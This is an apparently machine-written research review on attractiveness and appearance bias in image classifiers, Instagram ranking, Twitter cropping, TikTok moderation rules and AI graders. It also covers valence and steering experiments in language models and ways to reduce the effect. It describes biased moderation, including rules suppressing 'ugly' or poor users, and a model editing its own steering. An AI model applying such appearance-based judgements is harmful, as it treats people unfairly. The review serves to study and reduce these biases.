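Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Some classifiers estimate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's gave a score of 96% to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14% to a photograph of two men in underwear. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence.

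The two underwear photographs may have differed in pose and lighting as well as gender. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, ran a better-controlled test on himself. He scored below 22% when bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was merely beside him. The bra probably didn't make him better looking, so the classifier seems to have been responding to the garment.

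The journalists also posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Within an hour, the photograph of the women had 8 views and the one of the men had 655. Views of a single post can vary for many reasons, and the test can't show that LinkedIn used the classifier. Microsoft said its initial checks did not suggest that false alarms were disproportionately common for women. The Guardian published scores for individual pictures, not error rates for the whole set, so its results can't confirm or refute Microsoft's claim. The companies may have changed their classifiers since then.

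Even a reliable gap between women's and men's raciness scores would not be evidence of a halo effect. The classifier is supposed to measure raciness, so a wrong score is an error about that attribute, not a favourable impression spreading to other attributes. The journalists also did not measure attractiveness. To test for a halo effect, they would have needed to compare more and less attractive people in the same clothes and pose, and to include violations unrelated to sex.

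In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) varied attractiveness, but only through the prompts for an image generator. They made 26,400 pictures of men and women with two versions of Stable Diffusion, with prompts that included words such as "attractive", "unattractive" and "intelligent". An automatic detector flagged the pictures of women as not safe for work more often than those of men. But the generated women also showed more skin, whatever trait the prompt named, and the researchers acknowledge that such detectors may be biased against women. The gap could therefore come from the generator, the detector or both.

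The 2025 study *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* complicates the idea that attractive people look more sexual. People rated generated pictures as less suitable for work when the prompts were negative, regardless of gender. The generator may have put different content in those pictures, so the study doesn't test how people would judge the same scene with a plainer person in it.

Looks could also affect moderation by causing software to misclassify gender. In 2023, Instagram allowed pictures of men's nipples but not women's, and software that enforces such a rule has to tell men from women. Doh and colleagues gave three gender classifiers cropped faces from the newer version of Stable Diffusion. One, InsightFace, correctly classified 83.0% of the women generated without a trait in the prompt but only 49.2% of the "unattractive" ones. A moderation system that made the same mistakes would apply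 the women's rule more consistently to attractive women, even if it didn't rate them as more sexual. Another classifier, FairFace, correctly classified at least 88.7% of the women for every negative trait. The researchers took the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so some of the apparent mistakes may be images of women who looked like men.

Lighting can have a similarly mechanical effect. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) explains that early detectors measured the proportion of skin-coloured pixels in an image, which made them sensitive to lighting and skin colour. Warm light on a beige wall might raise such a detector's score without creating any impression of the person.

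### Which posts Instagram showed

A feed can promote the same pictures that a moderation system treats with suspicion. Kayser-Bril, in *Undress or fail*, describes a 2020 experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, and the European Data Journalism Network. Twenty-six volunteers followed a selection of 37 professional content creators on Instagram. A browser add-on regularly opened each volunteer's feed and recorded the posts at the top. The researchers then compared these with the 1,737 posts that the creators had published, using the ratio

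lift = share of posts shown / share of posts published

Posts with women in bikinis or underwear, or with bare-chested men, made up 21% of those published but 30% of those shown. The pictures of women were 54% more likely to appear than expected, and those of men 28% more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear. Creators could apparently gain reach by showing more skin, up to the point where a picture broke Instagram's ban on nudity.

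Facebook, Instagram's owner, called the research flawed and said the company ranked posts by users' interests, not by "the presence of swimwear". But a patent it published in 2015 listed people's "state of undress" among the features that could help predict engagement. The statement and the patent are compatible if users engage more with such pictures and the ranking system learns from that. The patent also doesn't show whether Facebook ever used this feature.

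In a methods paper with the same title, Schacht (2020) reports that about a third of the volunteers with enough data did not show the overall pattern. A few volunteers supplied a large share of the data. The statistical test treated all 3,177 sightings of posts as independent, although they involved only 549 posts, so the results are less certain than the test implies.

Swimwear photographs also differ from pictures of food in that they show people. In a later Dutch experiment, AlgorithmWatch and its partners found that Instagram probably favoured pictures of faces and pushed down pictures containing text. Some of the lift may therefore come from showing a person at all. Comparing swimwear photographs with clothed photographs of the same creators would help separate the effect of swimwear from the effect of showing a person. Neither experiment measured whether more attractive people got more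 reach.

### How Twitter cropped photographs

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically for previews, which could cut some people out of a group picture. Its model gave each point on a grid a saliency score, a prediction of how strongly that point would draw people's eyes. The software then placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. If one face scored even slightly higher than the one next to it, the crop would favour that face every time anyone posted the picture.

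In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, an audit from inside the company, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) placed photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which photograph contained the model's highest score. They sampled 10,000 pairs for each comparison between groups. The model favoured White women over Black men in 63.5% of pairs. When it scored each photograph alone, the preference for White people reversed among men and shrank among women, but the preference for women remained. Many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so the researchers suggest the model may have been responding to the contrast with light skin. They consider this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

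Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of each gender and found at most three crops per gender that missed the head, usually because of an object such as a number on a sports jersey. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found the problem in 138 of 336 red-carpet photographs of women (41%). They had deliberately chosen full-length pictures with logos in the background, so this isn't the rate for ordinary photographs. The highest-scoring points in the bad crops they examined were on logos or fashion accessories, so the cause seems to have been mostly text and objects, even though the crops looked like sexualisation. On the same photographs, Google's cropping tool cut off part of the face in only three cases, and Apple's saliency model in none.

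In August 2021, Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who found biases in its image-cropping model. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won by editing computer-generated faces to raise their saliency scores. According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, lightening the skin raised the score in 37% of cases, making the face look more stereotypically feminine did so in a quarter, and making it look younger did so in 18%. Slimmer faces also scored higher.

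These edits resemble the effects of a beauty filter, so Kulynych's entry comes closer than the other cropping audits to testing attractiveness. But he often changed several features together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. A high saliency score also means only that the model predicts people will look at a face, not that it rates the person favourably. Verő's *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* compared pictures from richer and poorer homes and found that the model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms.

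These cropping results are now mainly of historical interest because Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped in its main mobile feed in May 2021.

### TikTok's rules against "ugly" users

In 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* published TikTok's internal rules for human moderators. The rules barred videos from the For You feed, TikTok's main source of recommendations, if the person had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" or too many wrinkles. Slums, run-down housing and even a cracked wall could also disqualify a video, though moderators could make an exception for beautiful rural scenery. The stated reason was that such videos might make new users less likely to stay.

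The company's rules made looks a criterion, so a moderator who limited an unattractive person's reach was following policy. That decision is not evidence of a halo effect, but such decisions could later create one in a model trained on them without the rules. The model might learn that unattractive people and poor homes are signs of bad content, and apply this under a different policy.

A separate document for livestreams set a one-week suspension for wearing a bikini away from a beach or similar setting. TikTok's moderators could therefore penalise people for looking unattractive or for showing too much skin. A company spokesman said the appearance rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use when The Intercept obtained them. The document containing those rules does not mention bullying, and the outlet's sources said they applied until at least late 2019.

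### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested multimodal models as moderators by varying attractiveness, polish or mood while keeping the violation the same. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a similar gap in fairness research: audits of moderation have covered only text, and audits of multimodal models have covered other tasks. There is therefore no direct evidence that these models are lenient towards attractive people. Human judges aren't always lenient towards them, as Makin and colleagues found with students accused of plagiarism.

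*SafetyPairs* (2025) already provides half of the necessary design. It uses image editing to make pairs of images that differ only in a feature that matters to a safety policy, such as an insulting gesture. Its benchmark has more than 3,020 images in nine categories. Researchers could add a second edit that changes the person's attractiveness but not the gesture. Each scene would then have four versions, showing a more or less attractive person with or without the violation.

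The model should judge all four under one written policy. *SafeVision* (2025) shows why with a nude artwork that counts as adult content under one instruction and as normal content under another. Existing classifiers also differ in policy and strictness. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four classifiers flagged between roughly 9% and 19% of the same set of generated images, but they agreed on which of the main sets was the least safe. Comparisons within each classifier may therefore be more consistent than the absolute rates.

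People should check whether each picture breaks the policy, because automatic labels can be poor. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels for 400 generated images and found agreement of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%.

The researchers should then report two error rates for each level of attractiveness:

false removal rate = permitted pictures removed / all permitted pictures

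false approval rate = violating pictures approved / all violating pictures

The combination of changes helps identify the cause.

| What the more attractive version does | False removals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model lenient | Fall | Rise |
| Makes the model suspect sexual content | Rise | Fall |
| Makes the evidence clearer | Fall | Fall |
| Distracts the model | Rise | Rise |

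Overall accuracy could hide these patterns. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 permitted and 1,000 violating pictures of plain-looking people, and on the same numbers of pictures of attractive people. With plain-looking people, it wrongly removes 100 pictures and wrongly approves 200. With attractive people, it wrongly removes 60 and wrongly approves 240. It makes 300 errors on each set, so its accuracy is 85% on both, although it is more lenient with attractive people. Models also differ in which error they tend to make. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested how well models judged whether content was suitable to appear beside advertising. Gemini models caught more of the unsuitable content, while GPT-4o and its smaller version raised fewer false alarms.

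Matched pairs also make the test more sensitive. In the example, the drop from 100 to 60 false removals might consist of 70 pictures that the model removed only in the plain version and 30 that it removed only in the attractive one. If looks made no difference, these 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5 in each count. A 70 to 30 split is four standard deviations from even and would be very unlikely by chance.

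On a real platform, most of the affected pictures would probably be permitted ones. Suppose users upload a million pictures of attractive people and 1% break the rules. The same 4-point changes would spare 39,600 permitted pictures from removal and let through 400 more violations. The platform would still remove permitted pictures of plainer people at the old rate.

To separate leniency from sexualisation, the experiment needs both sexual and non-sexual policies, and edits that leave clothing, pose and visible skin unchanged. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who found that reward optimisation can sexualise generated women, offer a useful check on visible skin. They divide the area of bare body skin by the area of the whole visible person, excluding the face from the bare skin so that close-up portraits don't count as undressed.

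Mood needs more care than attractiveness because it can change what a picture means. Warm light and smiling faces might be irrelevant to a rule against showing weapons, but they could be evidence under a rule against glorifying violence. The researchers would have to specify in the written policy whether mood counts before running the test.

Outsiders can run this experiment on any model they can access, but it would show only removals and severity ratings. Reach also depends on users' behaviour and on ranking software inside the platform. Kayser-Bril likewise says that firm conclusions about Instagram would require the company's own data and systems.

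## Why it happens, and whether "affective" is the right word

Several mechanisms could lead a model to rate people as more ambitious after a beauty filter is applied to their photos. The model may have learned from captioned pictures to associate good looks with certain traits. It may have learned the preferences of the people who rated its training examples. Or a pleasant picture may activate a general representation of good and bad inside the model, which then affects its other judgments. Psychologists who call the human halo effect affective mean that a general response of this kind drives it, so the word fits models only if they have such a representation and it produces the effect.

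### What each explanation predicts

Let b be how attractive a face is, and t_k what the rest of the application implies about trait k. If the model has learned separate associations, its score for each trait is

s_k = t_k + a_k b

where a_k is the strength of the link between beauty and that trait. If valence carries the effect, beauty first changes one shared quantity, v, which then changes every score:

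s_k = t_k + λ_k v, where v = cb + u

Here c is how much beauty raises v, λ_k is how strongly v affects trait k, and u is the contribution of everything else in the input that is pleasant or unpleasant. An experiment that varies only the faces can't separate the two explanations, because a_k might equal λ_k times c for every trait.

Shared valence and learned associations between beauty and particular traits lead to different predictions when something other than the face is pleasant. Suppose a filter raises an applicant's competence rating by 0.30 points and honesty rating by 0.10, and a picture of a sunny lake beside the application raises the competence rating by 0.15. If shared valence is the cause, the lake should also raise the honesty rating by 0.05, keeping the same three-to-one ratio. If the cause is associations with beauty, the lake should affect neither rating.

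| Test | Learned associations | Raters' taste | Shared valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verdicts change | Those that captions link to beauty | Mainly overall preference | Any verdict about good or bad |
| A model with no training on human preferences | Shows the effect | Doesn't show it | May show it |
| An unrelated pleasant picture in the prompt | No effect | No effect on traits | Raises scores |
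| Holding the valence representation constant | Little change | Little change | The effect shrinks |

In the beauty-filter experiment by Gulati and colleagues, the filter affected answers about confidence much more than answers about honesty. Separate associations explain this easily. Shared valence can also explain it if λ_k is much smaller for honesty. But two models called filtered faces peaceful slightly less often, which is harder to explain by shared valence because a general good impression shouldn't lower the score for a good trait.

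### Associations from captioned images

If the captions in CLIP's training data describe attractive people as confident or successful more often than they do plain people, training will move the vectors for attractive faces closer to the vectors for those words, even if the model doesn't favour the faces.

The 2024 study *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* supports this explanation. It compared 43 CLIP models and found that the more widely people share an impression, the more closely the models reproduce it. Captions probably mention trustworthiness much less often than hair colour, which may be why only the models with the most training data reproduced human judgements of trustworthiness.

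Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models with different training data, architectures and sizes. They measured how much more closely each model associates one group than another with pleasant things. For each picture or word w, they calculated

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant items - average similarity to unpleasant items

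and then, for groups X and Y,

d = (average s in X - average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both groups

If flowers average 0.05 and insects 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the effect size d is 1. About 79% of the 3,406 results matched known human associations, which favour flowers over insects, young people over old people, and White Americans over Black Americans.

The training dataset predicted these biases better than anything else about the model, while architecture made little difference. Models whose training data had been selected by a neural network had values of d about 0.6 higher than the baseline. Developers filter data this way to make models more accurate, but in many tests, more accurate models also had stronger associations. The correlation was 0.78 for a preference for musical instruments over weapons, which is not a harmful bias. A model that learns more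 about the world from its training data may also learn stronger associations, both fair and unfair.

The datasets differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which images or captions cause a bias. Ghate and colleagues also didn't test attractiveness. Because they measured closeness to pleasant things in general, rather than to traits such as ambition, their results aren't evidence for separate associations over shared valence. A model may acquire a general representation of good and bad by learning from captions.

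Image generators have similar associations. Doh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion tends to pair attractive faces with positive attributes and unattractive faces with negative ones. A learned link between words and faces is enough to produce this pattern, since a generator doesn't judge anyone. But Stability AI used LAION's aesthetic predictor to choose training images for early versions, so raters' taste may have contributed.

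Networks can learn to detect beauty without attractiveness ratings. PsyPost describes research in which units selective for attractive faces emerged spontaneously in two image networks. The units also worked on 200 photographs of real people of various races. However, a network could detect beauty without favouring it.

Raters' taste is the better explanation for reward models, since CLIP lacks the preference for attractive faces that appears in models trained on people's choices. It is less convincing for judgements of character, because a rater who picks the prettier of two pictures gives the model no information about whether the person in it is ambitious.

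### Feelings as information

The best-known account of how a feeling could affect an unrelated judgement is that people use their current feelings as information, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983. People asked how satisfied they are with life could review their health, work and friendships, but it is quicker to notice how they feel at that moment. In a small telephone study, students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The gap largely disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, apparently because the question led students on rainy days to discount their low mood as an effect of the weather.

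The same process could produce a halo effect. A manager who enjoys looking at an applicant might mistake that pleasure for a sign of competence. If so, reminding the manager where the pleasure comes from should weaken the effect.

Later studies have found little support for the weather result. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared local weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood affects life satisfaction, with larger samples than the original, and found mostly small or undetectable effects. But people know a lot about their own lives, so mood might matter more when they judge something ambiguous.

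*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews studies in which people and animals in a bad mood interpret ambiguous things more negatively. In a typical animal experiment, one cue signals a reward and another a punishment, and the researchers then present a cue halfway between them. Animals in a negative state more often respond as if it signals the punishment. But two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects. In a 2001 study, frightened people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. So even in people, a single scale from good to bad doesn't fully explain how feelings affect judgement.

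### The argument for an affective halo in models

Applied to models, the argument has four premises:

1. Models have stable preferences among images.
2. These preferences rest on a general representation of valence.
3. That representation is active while a model grades something.
4. Changing it changes the grade.

If all four are true, and an attractive face raises valence, the face could raise a competence score in the way Schwarz and Clore thought sunshine raised life satisfaction. Here a preference is a consistent pattern of choices, and valence is a pattern of activity that separates good from bad, so the argument doesn't require the model to feel anything.

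### Preferences among images

Richard Ren and colleagues measured preferences in 56 models for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). As Williams describes the method, the model receives two experiences, such as two pictures or two conversations, and must answer which one made it "more happy / less sad". The researchers then give each experience an average utility μ and a spread σ, choosing the values that best predict the model's choices:

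P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. If A's average utility is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A 76% of the time. Most models were consistent enough for this formula to predict their choices well, and larger models were more consistent.

*Be Nice to Your AIs, Study Might Suggest* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of one model's favourite images, which included mountain lakes, rainforests, sleeping cats, and happy children and families. Its least favourite included violence, spiders, skulls, screaming faces and notorious criminals.

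Ren and colleagues also generated images by starting with random pixels and repeatedly changing them to raise the model's preference for the image. People see only coloured noise in these images, but models describe kittens, baby pandas and a woman holding a laughing baby.

*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes a test in which models had to find the images they preferred by trial and error. Each of four options led to a different pool of images: optimised favourites, good natural images, bad natural images, and images optimised to be as unappealing as possible. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the optimised favourites 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

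The first premise therefore holds for the models in these tests, although the optimised images had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. It is less clear how much the premise matters for job applications. Two photographs of the same applicant differ much less than a mountain lake and a skull, so a model with a clear preference between the lake and the skull may barely respond to a beauty filter. A smile might matter more than attractiveness, since happy faces were among the favourites.

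### Whether there is one general valence

Preferences could come from one representation of good and bad or from many separate ones. Ren and colleagues have some evidence for a common source. They optimised images only to make the model choose them, but according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the images also raised its self-reported happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made its other answers more positive. But across 42 models, self-reports and choices had an average correlation of only 0.47.

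The researchers also found that a linear formula applied to the internal activity of 12 open models predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the utilities calculated from the choices themselves (84.6%). But they didn't test whether changing this activity would change the choices, so it might accompany the preferences without causing them.

Williams discusses two other candidates for a valence representation. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about 171 emotions, and calculated a vector for each emotion. The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a text maze with rewarded and punished squares. They found a direction in its activity that separated success from failure,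 both in the maze and on unrelated mathematics problems.

Han and colleagues' direction is related to the pleasantness dimension of the emotion vectors, but the two are not the same. Success lay towards the pleasant end and failure towards the unpleasant end, but the cosine similarity was only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If models had a single valence representation, both methods should have found the same direction.

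The best evidence for images comes from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They calculated vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three multimodal models, once from stories and once from pictures of faces or emotional scenes. Both times, the main dimension along which the vectors differed broadly matched human ratings of valence. This match was fairly stable across different sets of stories or pictures.

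The text and picture vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but the relations among emotions were partly the same in both. When the researchers rotated the text vectors to fit the picture vectors for five emotions, the sixth text vector usually also moved closer to its picture counterpart. Still, six emotions provide only weak evidence for a general scale of valence. Happiness is the only clearly positive one, so the main dimension may mostly separate happiness from the rest.

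Gilg and colleagues came closest to finding a representation that produces preferences. Adding a vector to Gemma-3-27B's activations could make it choose a task it would normally reject. But removing the vector barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and adding the equivalent vector to a larger Qwen model had no effect. The evidence therefore only partly supports the second premise. Models have several related representations of good and bad, but no study has shown that a single one underlies their preferences among images.

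### Valence during grading

No study appears to have recorded a valence representation while a multimodal model scored an applicant, a product or a document. The closest behavioural evidence is in Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi's *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate 347 images for beauty, 32 emotions, and sensations in seven parts of the body, and compared the ratings with those of more than 500 people from an earlier study.

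People and models linked beauty with many emotions in similar ways. Both gave higher beauty ratings to images they associated with joy, admiration or satisfaction, and lower ratings to images they associated with anxiety or disgust. All three models also gave higher beauty ratings to images they associated with awe, but people did not. The models' beauty ratings were about 1.4 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale.

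People and models differed greatly in the bodily sensations they reported. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for more beautiful images, while many of the models' answers linked beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. A model has no hands or feet, so its answers presumably come from what it has learned about how people describe such sensations. Its answers about joy could come from the same source, so Abe and colleagues' results can't show that anything like joy contributed to the beauty ratings. Even if it did, that wouldn't be a halo effect, because pleasure is a reasonable basis for judging beauty.

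Internal measurements give the third premise some indirect support. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors become active when a model reads emotional text, even when nobody asks about emotion. When Xing and colleagues removed the part of a model's activity that contained its emotion vectors, the model became much worse at recognising emotions in faces, so it normally uses them for that task. Whether it also uses them to judge competence is unknown.

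*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) surveys research on good and bad states in models and finds the strongest evidence in steering experiments, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. But steering can give a representation an influence it doesn't have in ordinary use, so these experiments are better evidence for the fourth premise than the third.

### Steering a model's verdict

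In their steering experiments, Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors to the parts of a model's activity that represent the picture. A happiness vector made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "safe" over "dangerous" when judging a face, while anger and fear vectors had the opposite effect.

The vectors changed which emotion the model detected in the face, which explains the change in its verdict more simply than a feeling would. An angry expression is a good reason to rate someone as dangerous. At a strength equal to half the typical size of the model's activity, a vector raised the log-probability of its emotion by an average of 4.96, which multiplies the probability by about 140. Random vectors of the same size raised the log-probability by only 0.19.

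The direction of the effects also fits this explanation better than one based on mood. Angry people tend to make optimistic judgements, but adding anger pushed the model towards "dangerous", just as fear did. Models may not have human moods, but an angry face is a plausible sign of danger whatever the viewer's mood.

Xing and colleagues also checked that steering didn't change everything the model reported about a face. Steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of images and its answer about gender for 2%. This shows the vectors are specific, but it doesn't test for a halo effect, because neither gender is better than the other. A test for a halo effect would measure whether happiness also makes a person seem more competent or punctual.

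Han and colleagues came closer to changing a grade on a stated criterion, in this case correctness. They asked their small model factual questions and then asked it whether its own answers were correct. Adding the vector for success made the model more likely to say "True" about the same answer, and adding the vector for failure made it less likely. But the researchers interpret the direction as the model's estimate of how well it is doing. Raising that estimate should make the model more confident in its answers, so this isn't clearly a case of valence affecting an unrelated judgement.

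The best evidence that valence can affect a later choice comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). The researchers built a valence vector for each of seven text models from passages about states such as contentment and dread. Each model then read and wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, over 12 turns. The researchers steered the model only on the six turns about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in.

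Steering with positive valence led to more pleasant descriptions, which could have influenced the choice by themselves. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran another version in which the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. They applied the steering only while the model reread its passages about one zone. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache and reuses them when it answers. The words were now the same in every condition, and only the stored results differed.

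To measure the effect, they calculated

m = log(probability of the steered zone) - log(probability of the other zone)

and compared m with and without steering. If steering raised m from 0 to 0.4, for example, a model that had been evenly divided would choose the steered zone 60% of the time. More positive steering made the steered zone more likely to win, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random vectors had much smaller effects, averaging near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

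This resembles a halo effect, because a favourable state unrelated to a place makes the place more attractive later. But the zones had no real qualities, so the model wasn't ignoring better evidence. It also chose where to go rather than grading anything, and there were no images. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for choices between otherwise equal options, but untested for a grader that has a résumé or a product description to judge from.

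Berg and Kaiser also examined versions of one model from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after training on example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training may therefore affect a halo both by passing on a preference for certain pictures and by teaching the model to use valence when choosing.

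### What would make the effect affective

Williams cites a distinction between affective valence, which is a pleasant or unpleasant response, and semantic valence, which is knowledge that something is good or bad. An estate agent can value a house more highly for its view without enjoying the view. Similarly, a model's representation of an applicant as good could raise every score without the model being in anything like a good mood. The experiments on models don't separate the two kinds of valence.

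Williams accepts that the studies found internal states with some basic features of valence. The states separate positive from negative, vary in strength, and respond consistently to circumstances. But preferences, beliefs about value, and beliefs about someone else's feelings could also have these features. The last possibility matters particularly for photographs. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors represent the feelings of the model's own character, the user, and people in stories. If a happiness vector is active while a model processes a photograph of a smiling applicant, it may represent the applicant's happiness rather than the model's response to the applicant.

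The wording of the preference test is another problem, because asking which picture made the model happier assumes that pictures can make it happy and may prompt it to play the part of someone with feelings. Williams also notes that models learn in training which subjects are inappropriate, and that this could explain why they end some conversations and report disliking them. The same training could equally explain why they rank violent images low.

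Williams considers several features missing from the evidence, including any attempt by a model to change its own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. A month later, Berg and Kaiser reported something close to this. When they gave one model tools to control its own steering, it regularly removed negative valence, more often when the valence was stronger. It removed random vectors significantly less often, and it did not similarly tend to give itself positive valence. However, the model could read what it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to gloomy text rather than to the state itself.

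The effect in the zones experiment also seems to come from a value the model attached to the zone rather than from the model's mood, much as a person might remember a restaurant as good without feeling happy at the thought of it. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and it changed the model's predictions about where a third person would go. For the halo effects in graders, "affective" is still a hypothesis about the cause, and "attractiveness halo" describes the same behaviour without assuming it.

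### An experiment to separate association from valence

Researchers could test all four premises in one open multimodal model, since they can read and change its internal activity. They would first find a valence direction using landscapes, animals and stories, but no faces, so that the direction wouldn't simply detect beauty. They would then check that it predicts the model's choices among new pictures and that steering along it changes those choices.

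Next, they would have the model grade middling résumés with original and filtered photographs, and record the valence each time. They would use middling résumés because these leave room for interpretation. Williams proposes a similar test of whether steering changes how a model interprets ambiguous material.

The model would then grade the filtered versions again, with valence reset to its level for the original photograph and everything else unchanged. Suppose the competence score is 6.60 with the original photograph and 6.90 with the filtered one. If the reset lowers the filtered photograph's score to 6.65, five-sixths of the filter's effect depended on valence. If the score stays at 6.88, separate associations are a much better explanation. Resetting the activity along random directions would show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect. The researchers would also need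 to confirm that the model can still tell strong résumés from weak ones.

A shared representation could still be an opinion of the applicant rather than something like a mood. Researchers could test this by putting a picture of a lake or a rubbish dump at the start of the prompt, followed by two applications without photographs. A mood should affect both applicants' scores. They could then attach the picture to one application. If the model gives a good or bad value to whatever the picture accompanies, only that applicant's score should change. A lake would work better than an attractive face because people who saw very attractive applicants in the experiment by Alvero and colleagues rated the other candidates slightly lower, and a similar contrast could hide the effect of a mood.

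## What reduces the effect

An employer can stop a photograph from affecting a grader's score by removing the photograph, whatever causes the effect. This isn't possible when the grader has to judge the image itself, such as a generated picture or a scanned exam. The alternatives are to change the instructions, the model's internal activity, the finished score or the procedure for reaching a decision.

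### Changing what the model sees

Removing photographs has almost no downside when they aren't evidence for the grade. An employer has to remove them from every résumé, though, because some graders in the experiment by Kim and colleagues favoured any résumé with a picture.

Cropping a photograph can remove a bookshelf or an office but leaves the face. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, changed only the apparent race and gender of people in photographs. Their main findings held when they made simple changes to the framing of the pictures. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) suggests using avatars, or software that alters applicants' images to hide personal attributes. The effect of either proposal on a grader's scores is unknown.

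Replacing an image with a description may not remove the bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared stories that models wrote for users after learning their gender from either a sentence such as "I'm a woman" or a picture. The gender bias score was 21.4 with the sentence and 27.3 with the picture, so most of the bias was present without a picture. The two scores come from different models, a text-only one and its multimodal relative, so the picture may not have caused the difference.

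A description written by a model may also mention looks. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 called a female chief executive in a photograph "an attractive subject for the photo". A grader given this description instead of the photograph would still receive information about her looks. A fixed list of questions is safer than a free description. For a bag, the list might cover its size, its pockets and any visible damage. However, the grader would get no information about anything the list leaves out.

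### Telling the model to ignore appearance

Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score how well pictures matched their descriptions, and tested two changes to the prompt. One told the model to ignore stylistic changes that don't affect the match, and the other asked it to reason step by step. The table shows how much each edit raised the average score out of 5, with the percentage rise in brackets.

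| Edit to the picture | Standard prompt | Told to ignore style | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Brightness | +0.08 (5.9%) | +0.08 (6.2%) | +0.10 (5.7%) |
| Contrast | +0.09 (6.2%) | +0.09 (6.5%) | +0.08 (4.6%) |
| "Reference Image" written on it | +0.03 (2.3%) | +0.03 (2.3%) | +0.07 (3.7%) |
| Keyword written on it | +0.09 (6.6%) | +0.08 (6.2%) | +0.10 (5.6%) |
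| Whole prompt written on it | +0.08 (5.8%) | +0.07 (5.3%) | +0.11 (6.0%) |
| Black borders | +0.14 (10.4%) | +0.13 (10.1%) | +0.13 (7.4%) |
| Boxes around objects | -0.01 (-1.0%) | +0.02 (1.4%) | +0.07 (4.1%) |

The instruction to ignore style made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the number of points that black borders added. The increase fell from 10.4% to 7.4% mainly because the model gave higher scores to all the pictures, including the unedited ones. Averaged over the seven edits, the rise was 0.07 points with the first two prompts and 0.09 with step-by-step reasoning.

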